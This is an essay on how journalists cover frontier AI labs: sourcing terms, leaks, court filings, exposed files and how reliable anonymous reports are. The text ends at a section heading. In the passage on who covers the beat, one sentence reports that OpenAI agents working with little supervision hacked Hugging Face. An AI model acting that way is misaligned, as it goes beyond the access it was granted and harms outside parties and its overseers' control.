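# How journalists cover the AI race: sources, secrecy and holding labs to account

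## What press accountability means for AI companies

Press accountability is journalists' role in making powerful organisations explain what they do and face consequences for it. In artificial intelligence, those organisations are mostly companies. A few of them train the most capable AI models, the large programs behind chatbots, coding tools and automated agents. These companies largely decide for themselves how to build a model, how to test it for danger and when to release it, and the press first reported much of what outsiders know about those decisions.

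### The labs and the race

Frontier labs train the most capable AI models. In the United States, the main competitors at the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, though Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia also build their own models. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have families of models, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

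It is less clear what the companies are racing towards. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several possible goals: artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system with the full range of human mental abilities), recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), talent, the best models, or merely the models that score best on tests. Siegler adds that the companies do not like to call it a race in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) compared the endorsements with the release calendar. On 7 and 8 October Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace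 agent. These releases do not prove that nobody slowed down, since a company can release finished products while holding back its next training run. Somebody would need to see the companies' internal work to find out.

### What outsiders can see

Several frontier labs have been privately held, and such firms face few disclosure requirements, as Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism points out in *The AI stories we tell*. This has begun to change. Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites the company's filing for third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million, and commitments to buy or lease about $895.4 billion worth of goods and services, nearly all of it computing and infrastructure. Such figures help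 investors, but they don't show what data went into a model, how hard anyone tried to make it misbehave before release, or who inside the company objected.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of the gap. It gives 13 developers a score out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was about 40. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba formed a middle group averaging 36, and xAI scored 14. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible, at least for a firm that sells mainly to other businesses. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once a model was in use. Most publish safety test results, but often with too little detail about their methods for an outsider to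 repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

The 2024 and 2025 averages are not fully comparable, because the researchers rewrote their indicators for 2025 and added companies they had never scored before. The drop from 58 in 2024 therefore may not mean that labs have become much more secretive. Some companies clearly did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs, an otherwise open developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The 2024 round also produced a finding relevant to the press, which is that some information had been secret only because nobody had asked for it. When the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports that year, each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.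 But companies could decline, and the researchers had to gather the 2025 information on Anthropic, xAI and four others themselves.

Internal disputes are even harder to see. A lab can publish a test result without mentioning that its own staff thought the test was too weak, and outsiders have no document that would show the omission. Journalists usually learn about these disputes only when someone involved tells them.

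### Accountability, transparency and publicity

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences for it. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body the actor answers to. The actor explains and justifies its conduct to the forum, the forum asks questions and then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the duty to explain "answerability" and the consequences "enforceability".

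Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability. These include fines and dismissals, but also the collapse of a reputation, as happened to Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism and corruption. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Both points matter for journalists, whom Bovens names among the possible forums.

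Transparency means only that a company discloses information. This gives people who could hold the company to account something to work with, but nobody has to ask questions or act on the answers. For example, Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote. A buyer of ordinary shares now knows who controls the company but gains no power to remove them.

Publicity draws attention to AI companies but does not by itself hold them to account. In December 2025, TIME named "The Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, as it recalled in a staff memo about expanding its AI coverage (TIME, 2026). The title is among the most conspicuous forms of attention, but it did not oblige anyone to justify a decision.

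Bovens's definition of accountability is awkward to apply to AI companies. He wrote about public officials, who often have a formal duty to answer, while a lab may ignore a reporter's every question. By his definition, the press is therefore a weak forum, with the right to ask but no right to a reply. One may also wonder why a private company should answer to outsiders at all. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* offers a possible reason, affectedness: people who bear the effects of a decision may claim an account of it, even if they never delegated any power to those who made it. The paper concerns political decisions and acknowledges that people will dispute who is affected and how. The claim is at least easy to state for AI companies. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that Amodei himself spoke of the technology's "very real risks" on the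 day Anthropic's shares began trading.

### The press beside other overseers

Journalists are not the only people in a position to question a lab, and most of the others have stronger powers.

A board of directors can read internal documents and dismiss a chief executive, but how far it acts as a check depends on who chooses the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven, and shareholders cannot overturn this arrangement. Courts can force executives to testify and companies to hand over records, but only after somebody sues, and the process is slow. Moran notes that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Regulators can impose penalties where a law gives them the power. Some of those powers over frontier models were still being developed in 2026;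 in August, Siegler listed a White House plan to vet models before wide release among the structures "in the works".

Outside evaluators, the specialists who test models before release, see more of the technology than any reporter does. Amodei's essay asked for evaluators with "employee-like access" to labs, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. But evaluators get access only when a lab invites them. In NPR's October 2026 interview *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, the editor Brett Neely said evaluators had told one of his reporters that they do not get enough time with the models and that their results predict a model's later behaviour poorly.

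A reporter can cover a company without an invitation or a lawsuit and publish the same day, but cannot compel testimony, search the company's files or impose a penalty. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the media as a well-informed forum that cannot impose formal sanctions but acts like a prosecutor, trying to provoke a reaction from bodies that can.

In *The media and public accountability*, Schillemans and Jacobs (2016) distinguish four roles for the press, using the example of a Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers. Newspapers carried a mayor's complaint that the agency had lost control, which made the press a forum in its own right. The press was also a trigger, because members of parliament read the coverage and asked questions. Reporters then amplified the parliamentary debate by covering it. The fourth role, which Schillemans and Jacobs call the spark, needs no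 story, because officials who expect scrutiny may criticise and correct themselves beforehand.

The Dutch agency answered to a parliament that was ready to question it. When a story is about a frontier lab, there may be no such body to act on it, or the body may have the power to act and not use it. Much of the press's power depends on other institutions being able and willing to act on its reporting.

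### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on the press to hold frontier labs to account can now be set out. It has five premises:

1. Labs withhold information that the public needs.
2. Reporters can obtain that information.
3. What reporters publish is accurate.
4. Reporters and editors choose their stories independently.
5. Publication changes what labs or governments do.

The argument needs all of these premises, because accurate reporting doesn't change what a lab does unless someone acts on it, and acting on a false story does damage. But none of the premises has to hold every time, so the useful question is how often each one holds and under what conditions.

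Wan and colleagues partly support the first premise by showing that labs withhold a great deal. They do not show that the public needs all of this information, and a lab has legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help a rival copy its model or a criminal misuse it. The premise is most plausible for matters such as a failed safety test or a broken promise, where secrecy mainly protects the company from criticism.

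The last premise, that press coverage affects what labs do, is the hardest to check. If a lab drops a bad plan for fear of a headline, there may be no record that the press had any effect. Defenders of the press can always appeal to such cases, but sceptics can fairly ask for evidence that they occur.

There are four main objections to press scrutiny of AI companies. The first is that leaks do harm by exposing security weaknesses and trade secrets, or by making colleagues afraid to write down their doubts. The second is that coverage is bought or biased, and people who make this charge can cite Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, which looked at who pays for some of it. The third is that coverage amplifies the race, because treating each release as a move in a contest puts pressure on rivals to respond. The fourth is that coverage changes little, because a company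 can wait for attention to move on.

### Who covers the beat

Few reporters have covered AI, given the size of the subject. Early in 2025, Shakeel Hashim of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered it full-time and roughly 100 part-time, as a colleague reported in *The case for journalism on AI*. This was an informed guess from an organisation that exists to increase the number.

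Specialist outlets supply many of the exclusives and, increasingly, the staff. In October 2026 the New York Times hired two reporters from The Information, a technology business publication, one to cover Anthropic and the other to cover Musk's AI ventures, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times hires two new reporters on Tech team*. Assigning a reporter to a single AI company suggests how much the beat has grown. The Financial Times has a chief AI correspondent in San Francisco (ResponseSource, *Cristina Criddle takes up chief AI correspondent role at the Financial Times*). Jared Perlo, who covers AI for NBC News, discussed the beat with Rocket Drew of The Information on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Drew, 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

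Wire services supply AI news to outlets that have no AI reporter. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, the regional broadcaster MPR News ran the Associated Press report as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Newsletters such as Siegler's mainly comment on what others have reported, though TIME planned to turn its own AI newsletter into a daily briefing.

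Nearly all these posts are in the United States or London, and the companies reporters are assigned to cover are American. TIME's memo mentions a correspondent contributing AI stories from Asia, but that is little coverage for the dozens of Chinese developers on Gul's map.

Demand for AI coverage rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Neely told NPR's listeners that the Coxon story had changed the pace of the work, with more interest from both the audience and the network's own news programmes. His team responded partly by explaining the basics. In the week after the resignation, he edited a conversation about why people fear for humanity, which tried to separate hyperbole from real grounds for concern. This is one editor's account, and coverage had already begun to expand elsewhere. TIME announced its new AI correspondents on 31 August, about a week before Coxon resigned.

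AI companies can receive a lot of coverage with little scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters follow company announcements and seldom go back to check whether the product worked. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Neither quantifies the problem, but Neely's experience suggests how it arises even on a desk that is trying to avoid it. When OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, programs that act with little supervision, had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, his team did not at first grasp how serious this was. They took a few days to produce a response he was satisfied with, partly because the information was coming out "in dribs and drabs".

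## How reporters get information about AI labs

To hold a lab to account, reporters need to find out what it has withheld. Some of this information comes from people in or close to the companies, many of whom will speak only anonymously. The rest comes from records that someone was required to file or left public by mistake.

### Terms of attribution

A reporter and a source normally agree in advance what the reporter may publish and how the story will identify the source. Journalists have four standard terms for these agreements. The definitions in the table come from the Associated Press (2024). In the invented example, an engineer tells a reporter that a lab cut a safety test short.

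| Term | What the reporter may do | How the story might read |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Publish everything and name the source | "We stopped the test after two days," said Maria Lopez, an engineer at the lab. |
| Background | Publish on conditions negotiated with the source, who usually accepts a description of their position instead of a name | The lab stopped the test after two days, according to an engineer who worked on it. |
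| Deep background | Use the information without attributing it to anyone | The lab stopped the test after two days. |
| Off the record | Publish nothing | No story, unless the reporter finds the information elsewhere. |

Organisations define "on background" differently. An Oxford University Press textbook allows a reporter to quote a background source directly, but the training site Media Helping Media does not. The US State Department's ground rules let the official choose how they are described in print, whereas the Associated Press treats the description as negotiable. An engineer who says only "this is on background" may therefore be quoted word for word without expecting it.

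"Off the record" can mislead a source even more. Poynter, a journalism institute, holds that the reporter should not repeat such a remark to anyone, while the Associated Press lets its reporters try to get the information on the record from other people. A lab employee who expected the information to stay private could later read it in a story, attributed to a colleague. The San Francisco Chronicle requires its reporters to discuss the arrangement thoroughly with the source, because even journalists do not all understand the terms the same way. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends dropping the jargon and stating in plain words what the story will and will not contain.

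Companies also speak to reporters on background. A technology journalist with ten years' experience complained in the Columbia Journalism Review that every conversation that year with a representative of the five biggest technology companies had been on these terms. The arrangement benefits a company because its message appears in the publication's own voice, and nobody can quote the old statement back at it if the policy later changes. Explanations given this way are much less useful for holding companies to account because nobody has to stand behind them.

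Some newsrooms now limit when company spokespeople can speak on background. In 2021 The Verge, a technology news site, made on-the-record conversations the default for them, and Quartz and WIRED (2026) adopted similar rules. At WIRED, a conversation is on background only if the magazine has agreed to it, and a statement that arrives already marked "on background" may be published with a name attached. The editors of The Verge and Quartz told Press Gazette that companies had hardly objected, and The Verge's editor thought the reporting had often improved. The editors were judging their own policies, but their accounts suggest that companies had been getting background treatment mainly because nobody refused it.

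The Markup, an investigative site, refuses all background conversations with company officials. It cites a background email in which Amazon tried to discredit another news outlet, Reveal. A Reveal editor obtained and published the email. Associated Press guidance distinguishes a whistleblower who could lose a job, or in some countries their life, from a paid spokesperson who finds it inconvenient to be named.

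### Sources, tipsters, leakers and whistleblowers

A confidential source is a person whose identity the reporter knows and has promised not to reveal. Newspapers usually call such people "anonymous", which is misleading because their identity is hidden only from readers. An anonymous tipster is unknown even to the reporter. A tip can start an investigation, but the reporter cannot judge whether the tipster was in a position to know. The Associated Press forbids its staff to quote social media posts by people they cannot identify.

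A leaker releases information without authorisation, whatever the motive. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. The engineer in the table could be a confidential source because of the promise she received, and also a leaker because her employer did not consent and a whistleblower because of what she disclosed.

When a company authorises a "leak", it wants the information out, so this is not a leak in this sense. According to the public-relations site Bulldog Reporter, publicists now use deep background mainly to release news ahead of a policy announcement or to float an idea that the company can disown if people dislike it. Reporters can write "sources said" whether the information came from a publicist or a frightened engineer.

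An executive who briefs a reporter against a rival lab is harder to classify. She is a confidential source if the reporter has promised not to name her. She is not a leaker if her company approved the briefing and the material was not secret, and she is not a whistleblower if she never worked at the rival. Ronan Farrow encountered something similar during the 18 months he spent investigating Sam Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. In an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he described "relentless" spending on private investigators and opposition dossiers, and said that Elon Musk and his associates appeared to be pushing some of this material. Farrow spent months checking the most lurid claims about Altman and found no corroboration, though prominent executives were repeating them at parties as fact.

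The case is even harder if the executive used to work for the rival. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later founded AI companies. They wrote as insiders recording concerns about a colleague, but by the time the public read about the memos, both men had a commercial interest in OpenAI's reputation. That interest does not make the memos false or show that either man gave them to a reporter. But when a former OpenAI executive now heads a competing lab, readers need to know both facts to weigh the testimony.

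### From first contact to publication

Either the reporter or the source can make the first contact. Some reporters advertise a private way to reach them. Nolan (2026), for example, lists an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal under the Fortune story *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. More often, perhaps, the reporter calls first and hears very little. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people. Their sources were at first very wary of being quoted, but by the end former board members were criticising Altman on the record.

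The reporter then has to establish who the source is and how they know what they claim. The Associated Press accepts unnamed sources only if they are reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge, and only for information that is vital to the story and unavailable on other terms. An Associated Press manager must also learn the source's name and approve the material before the story goes to the editing desk. NPR (2025) similarly requires a senior editor to know each source's identity and how the source got the information. Someone besides the reporter therefore usually knows an unnamed source's name.

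Reporters next agree on terms with the source, ideally before the source has said anything important. Associated Press reporters start from the assumption that an interview is on the record, and at the end they try again to get any background material on the record. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative advises reporters to promise only that they won't attribute specific information to the source, not that they will never print the source's name. The broader promise can expose the source if, for example, a story names everyone else who attended a meeting. The agreement may also be a legally binding contract.

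Once the reporter and source have agreed on terms, the reporter looks for documents and for other people who know about the matter. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source when none is named, with a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is not in question. The second source has to be independent of the first, which is hard to guarantee inside a small group of executives. For example, *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his testimony in a lawsuit, discusses a memo he wrote to OpenAI's board that included a claim about how Altman had left an earlier job. Sutskever heard the claim from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, and he had not checked it with that executive. If a reporter had heard the claim from both Sutskever and Murati, both accounts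 would have come from that same conversation.

The reporter also has to ask the company for comment. The Associated Press requires its reporters to make a real effort to get a response from anyone a story shows in a bad light. This is fair, and it is also one of the better ways to test a story, since the company usually knows the facts. Farrow spent many hours on the phone with Altman as the article neared completion, and left out some material because Altman's objections seemed sound. But the company also learns what is coming and can prepare its reply. The Associated Press also bars reporters from writing that someone declined to comment if the story quotes that person anonymously.

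Finally, the reporter decides how to describe the source. The Associated Press does not allow "a source" alone, and it also wants the story to explain why the person asked for anonymity and, where relevant, what motive they had. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative suggests descriptions such as "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing", because they tell readers how the source knows. Reporter and source typically agree on the wording before publication, according to News Literacy Matters (2019). Their interests conflict, because each extra detail makes the claim more credible to readers but also makes the source easier to find. If only four people at a lab read the minutes, the suggested description would narrow the security team's search to those four at most.

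### Why insiders talk

Lab employees can lose their jobs for talking to reporters. A journalist who covers AI lists reasons people do it anyway in *Why Talk to Journalists*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Most of the reasons are unflattering. People want attention for their work, trade gossip, hope to damage competitors, enjoy feeling some power over a boss, or treat the reporter as a therapist. Talking to the press also feels high-status. A sense of obligation, such as wanting to educate the public, comes near the end of the list. The writer is puzzled by sources who act against their own interests, and quotes another AI journalist as saying that "no reasonable person would do this."

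A reader objected in the comments that this was far too cynical. The post calls sources' psychology unknowable but then lists an ordinary explanation, moral obligation. The reader argued that most people care about the public good, will make small sacrifices for strangers, and do not spend much time thinking about status. The journalist partly conceded the point, saying that some sources act from altruism and that journalists tend to be cynical.

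Neither of them had more than personal experience to go on. The reader's objection is strongest for confidential sources who take a serious risk. A person whose name never appears gets no public attention and little status, so those motives explain on-the-record interviews better than confidential ones. Revenge, office politics and the wish to steer coverage can still motivate confidential sources, because none of them requires being named. A source can also have mixed motives, and an engineer who dislikes her manager may be right that the manager hid a test result.

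The post urges people who work on AI safety to become sources for reporters, arguing that a single quotation can steer an article. Its example is a CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an unnamed former OpenAI employee said that the top companies were all "rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out". The quotation connected one death to the wider race. It may well be fair, but it is largely opinion, and the Associated Press does not grant anonymity for opinion, partly because readers cannot tell whether an unnamed critic has something to gain.

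The post's more practical advice is for lab employees to get to know a journalist over something trivial, so that they already have a contact when they have something serious to disclose. This would also help reporters, who could learn how reliable a person is before much depends on it.

Many insiders never talk, or do so only years later. Farrow blamed the silence of people around Altman on "a lot of cowardice" and the wish to stay in business with him. He compared them unfavourably with national-security whistleblowers, who risk prosecution, and said that wealthy executives had little to lose by speaking. That may be true of investors and board members, though they may also know the least about a particular model. It is less convincing for ordinary employees.

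### Thirty cases of anonymous disclosure

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises insiders who are thinking of raising concerns. Its *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases of insider disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 and individually describes the 16 that are about AI safety. Of those 16, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. The number of insiders behind a story ranges from one to more than 30.

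The number of sources behind three reports on AI companies ranged from one to more than 30. Reuters had one Meta employee as a source for its report that the company's chatbot rules had permitted "sensual" conversations with children. Its evidence was an internal document of about 200 pages, which Meta confirmed was genuine. Business Insider had no comparable document for its report that xAI staff were encountering requests for child sexual abuse material, so it relied on more than 30 current and former workers. The Financial Times used eight sources for its story that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

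A document can apparently substitute for many sources, but some stories have neither a document nor many sources. AIWI lists one key source, "a person familiar with the matter", for The Information's report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT to help find leakers. WIRED's account of OpenAI's reluctance to publish gloomy economic research relied on both four people and an internal message from an executive.

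These cases were chosen by AIWI, an advocacy group, so they show what happens but not how often. AIWI wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, and stories with large consequences help its case. It also defines safety broadly. One entry is about slow progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which is mainly a financial matter. Another, about OpenAI's subpoenas to its non-profit critics, relies heavily on named sources. The sources for a story about the use of xAI's chatbot inside the US government were largely federal employees, not lab insiders.

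AIWI also reports that it documented more anonymous disclosures in this one year than named cases in nearly a decade. That comparison depends on how hard AIWI looked for each kind, though it fits the common-sense view that people prefer not to be named. The collection is better evidence that reporters at several competing outlets repeatedly obtained internal information from at least three frontier labs within a year.

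### Court records and official filings

Some of the most revealing material about AI labs has come from people compelled to testify in lawsuits. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI over the company's turn from non-profit to for-profit, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. Sutskever confirmed that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought Altman should lose his job. He also confirmed that he had sent the memo, by then an exhibit in the case, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

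Depositions give reporters cross-examined testimony, which a leaked memo does not. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he admitted to OpenAI's lawyer that he had not verified some of what she told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A newspaper that had received only the memo would have printed the accusation without that admission.

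When the case went to trial in spring 2026, The Verge kept a running list of the emails, photographs and corporate documents that the court released. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported video testimony from Murati, who said that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, and that Musk had created "chaos" among executives. Court records can also reveal facts that a witness refused to give. At the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much his OpenAI shares were worth. Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, later noted that, according to unsealed evidence, Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion when Altman was fired.

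However, reporters do not choose what a court releases. Lawyers request the documents that help their clients, and the plaintiff in this case owned a competing lab. OpenAI argued that the suit's main purpose was to damage a competitor. Privileged conversations stay secret, and much of the evidence was years old by the time the public saw it.

Company filings are more current, but they cover only what a securities regulator or local authority needs to know. Anthropic's stock-market filing, for example, set out its spending commitments and who controls its votes. Planning and environmental records deal with buildings and machines. In 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The application looked routine on its own, but it became news when somebody compared it with aerial photographs published by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group,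 which showed 35 turbines on the site.

Public-records laws let anyone request government documents, so reporters can use them to learn about an AI lab only through its dealings with officials. New Scientist used Britain's freedom-of-information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations held by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and published them in March 2025. The request worked because Kyle was using the chatbot in his job as a minister, but it gave the magazine no right to OpenAI's own files.

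### Web pages, code and job advertisements

Labs also publish things by accident. In March 2026, Nolan reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The company's publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and no one had done so for some files. The exposed files included plans for a retreat for European chief executives and a draft announcement of a model that Anthropic described as its most capable yet.

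Fortune handled the files much as it might have handled a leak from a person. It asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review them, and it told Anthropic about the problem. Anthropic closed off the files, blamed human error, and confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called a "step change" in capabilities. Fortune had no source to protect, but it still had to consider other people's privacy. Nolan mentioned that one image's title referred to an employee's parental leave, but did not identify anyone.

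Days later Anthropic exposed around 500,000 lines of source code, in roughly 1,900 files, in a release of its coding tool, Claude Code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the exposure, called it a packaging error and said no sensitive customer data was involved. People who read such code can learn how a product works and sometimes find unannounced features, though they cannot tell from the code whether the company will ever switch those features on.

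Nolan notes that AI coding tools can now search public systems for exposed files and spot naming patterns that a person would miss. Reporters and criminals may therefore find such files more often. But exposed files are a matter of luck, and those Anthropic left open were mostly marketing material rather than a record of arguments about whether the model was safe.

Labs publish job advertisements deliberately, but can still reveal more in them than they intend. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Reporters would have to ask people inside the company why the post was open and how much power the new head would have.

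### Reporting on Chinese labs

Reporters covering Chinese labs from abroad have a harder time finding insiders. China lets foreign news organisations employ Chinese citizens only as assistants, not as reporters, and it can refuse to renew correspondents' visas. Sources also face greater risks, because a Chinese engineer who gives internal documents to a foreigner may be prosecuted under broad laws on espionage and state secrets. An American engineer who talks to a newspaper mainly risks being fired and sued.

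Some insiders talk anyway. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Other claims come from foreign officials. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export rules barred from China. The official may have seen intelligence that no reporter could obtain. But the US government writes those rules and regards China as its main competitor in AI, so the official, like an executive who briefs against a rival, had a reason to make DeepSeek look bad, and readers could not check the evidence.

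Public documents on Chinese labs are sometimes better than those on American ones. DeepSeek publishes technical papers, and in September 2025 it reported in Nature that training its R1 model cost $294,000. That figure excluded the cost of R1's base model, which was much more expensive. In the paper's supplementary material, Reuters found DeepSeek's first acknowledgement that it owned Nvidia's A100 chips. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, and its competitor MiniMax published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors could read their accounts months before Anthropic's shares began trading. For an October 2025 report on the Chinese military's interest in DeepSeek, Reuters searched procurement records, patents and research papers.

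Reporters can also test the models. In January 2025 The Guardian asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and it would not answer. Such a test shows how a product behaves, but not who chose that behavior or whether anyone at the company objected. Insiders have often supplied that information about American labs, but none of the 16 cases AIWI describes concerns a Chinese company.

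## How reliable reports from unnamed sources are

Inside information helps hold a lab to account only if it is correct. When a story relies on an unnamed source, readers need to know whether the source exists, whether the source was in a position to know, and whether the claim is true. These questions are separate, but people often treat a good answer to one as an answer to all three.

### Existence, knowledge and truth

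Checking that an unnamed source exists is mostly the newsroom's job. At the Associated Press and NPR, an editor must know the source's name, so a reporter who invented a source would also have to deceive the editor. This rule doesn't protect against a real source who is mistaken.

Whether a source was in a position to know depends on the claim. An engineer who ran a safety test knows how long it lasted, but she may have heard only office gossip about why the chief executive cut it short. A reporter can quote her on both points and describe her the same way each time. Even a well-placed source may misremember, misunderstand or lie.

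A document helps because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and the company can confirm that it is genuine, as Meta did with its chatbot rules. But what a genuine document says may still be wrong.

Having several sources protects against one person's error if each learned about the matter separately. The Financial Times had eight sources for its story about OpenAI's shortened safety tests, and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, backed up the account, according to AIWI.

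When a company confirms an embarrassing report from unnamed sources, the report is very probably true, because the company has little reason to admit to a falsehood. A denial is weaker evidence, since a company may deny true stories as well as false ones. It also matters what the company denies. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab stopped a safety test after two days, well before the planned end. If the lab replies that the test ran for three days, it has disputed a detail but not the main claim that the test ended early. If it replies that it completed the test as planned, it has denied the whole story. If it only calls the story "misleading", it has neither disputed a particular detail nor denied the whole story.

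### What a second source adds

Independence matters because each independent source who makes a claim multiplies the odds that it is true. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. A second independent source raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a third to 27 to 1.

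If all three sources are repeating a story they heard from the same colleague, the second and third add no evidence, because they would say the same thing whether the colleague was right or wrong. The table also shows results for a more surprising claim, which the reader at first gives only a 10% chance of being true.

| Evidence | Claim that starts at 50% | Claim that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
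| One source | 75% | 25% |
| Two independent sources | 90% | 50% |
| Three independent sources | about 96% | 75% |
| Three sources repeating one colleague | 75% | 25% |

Most groups of sources are only partly independent of one another, because people who work together share some of their information and some of their prejudices. Readers usually can't tell how much they share, since reporters who cite "three people familiar with the matter" rarely explain how each of them knows.

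The same method works for denials. If a company would deny 95% of false stories about it and 80% of true ones, a denial lowers the probability that a story is true from 75% to only about 72%.

All these inputs are assumptions. Measuring how often unnamed sources are right would require a large set of anonymously sourced stories that other evidence later confirmed or refuted. Few stories about AI labs are ever settled that way, though some disputed ones have come closer.

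### The Q* letter

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) was published by Reuters in November 2023, just after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI. It reported that several researchers had written to the board before Altman was dismissed. Their letter reportedly warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story connected the discovery with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild and which some staff thought might lead to artificial general intelligence.

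Reuters had two sources, who called the letter one factor among a longer list of the board's grievances. It told readers that its reporters had not seen the letter, had received no reply from the researchers who wrote it, and could not verify what Q* could do. The Verge then cited an unnamed person who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

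One of Reuters' sources said that Mira Murati had told employees about Q* and the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. OpenAI was disputing the suggestion that Murati had confirmed the story, but it didn't say whether the story was true.

Other outlets soon repeated the claim. Hetzner (2023) wrote in Fortune the next morning that a breakthrough "may have contributed" to Altman's removal, citing the Reuters report and its two sources, so both articles relied on the same two people. The claim also grew stronger as it spread. By April 2024, Futurism referred to leaked claims that Altman had been fired over fears of Q*, though Reuters had reported only that the letter was one of several factors.

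More evidence has since emerged about the research than about the letter. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, to mid-2023. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, wondering how to alert people to machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He does not mention Q* or a letter, so any connection is an inference. But his account shows that a real advance both excited and troubled some OpenAI researchers a few months before the dismissal.

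The claim that the letter helped cause the dismissal has gained much less support. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her testimony is consistent with the letter being one of many grievances, but it is not evidence that it was. The letter has apparently never become public.

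### The design of Astra

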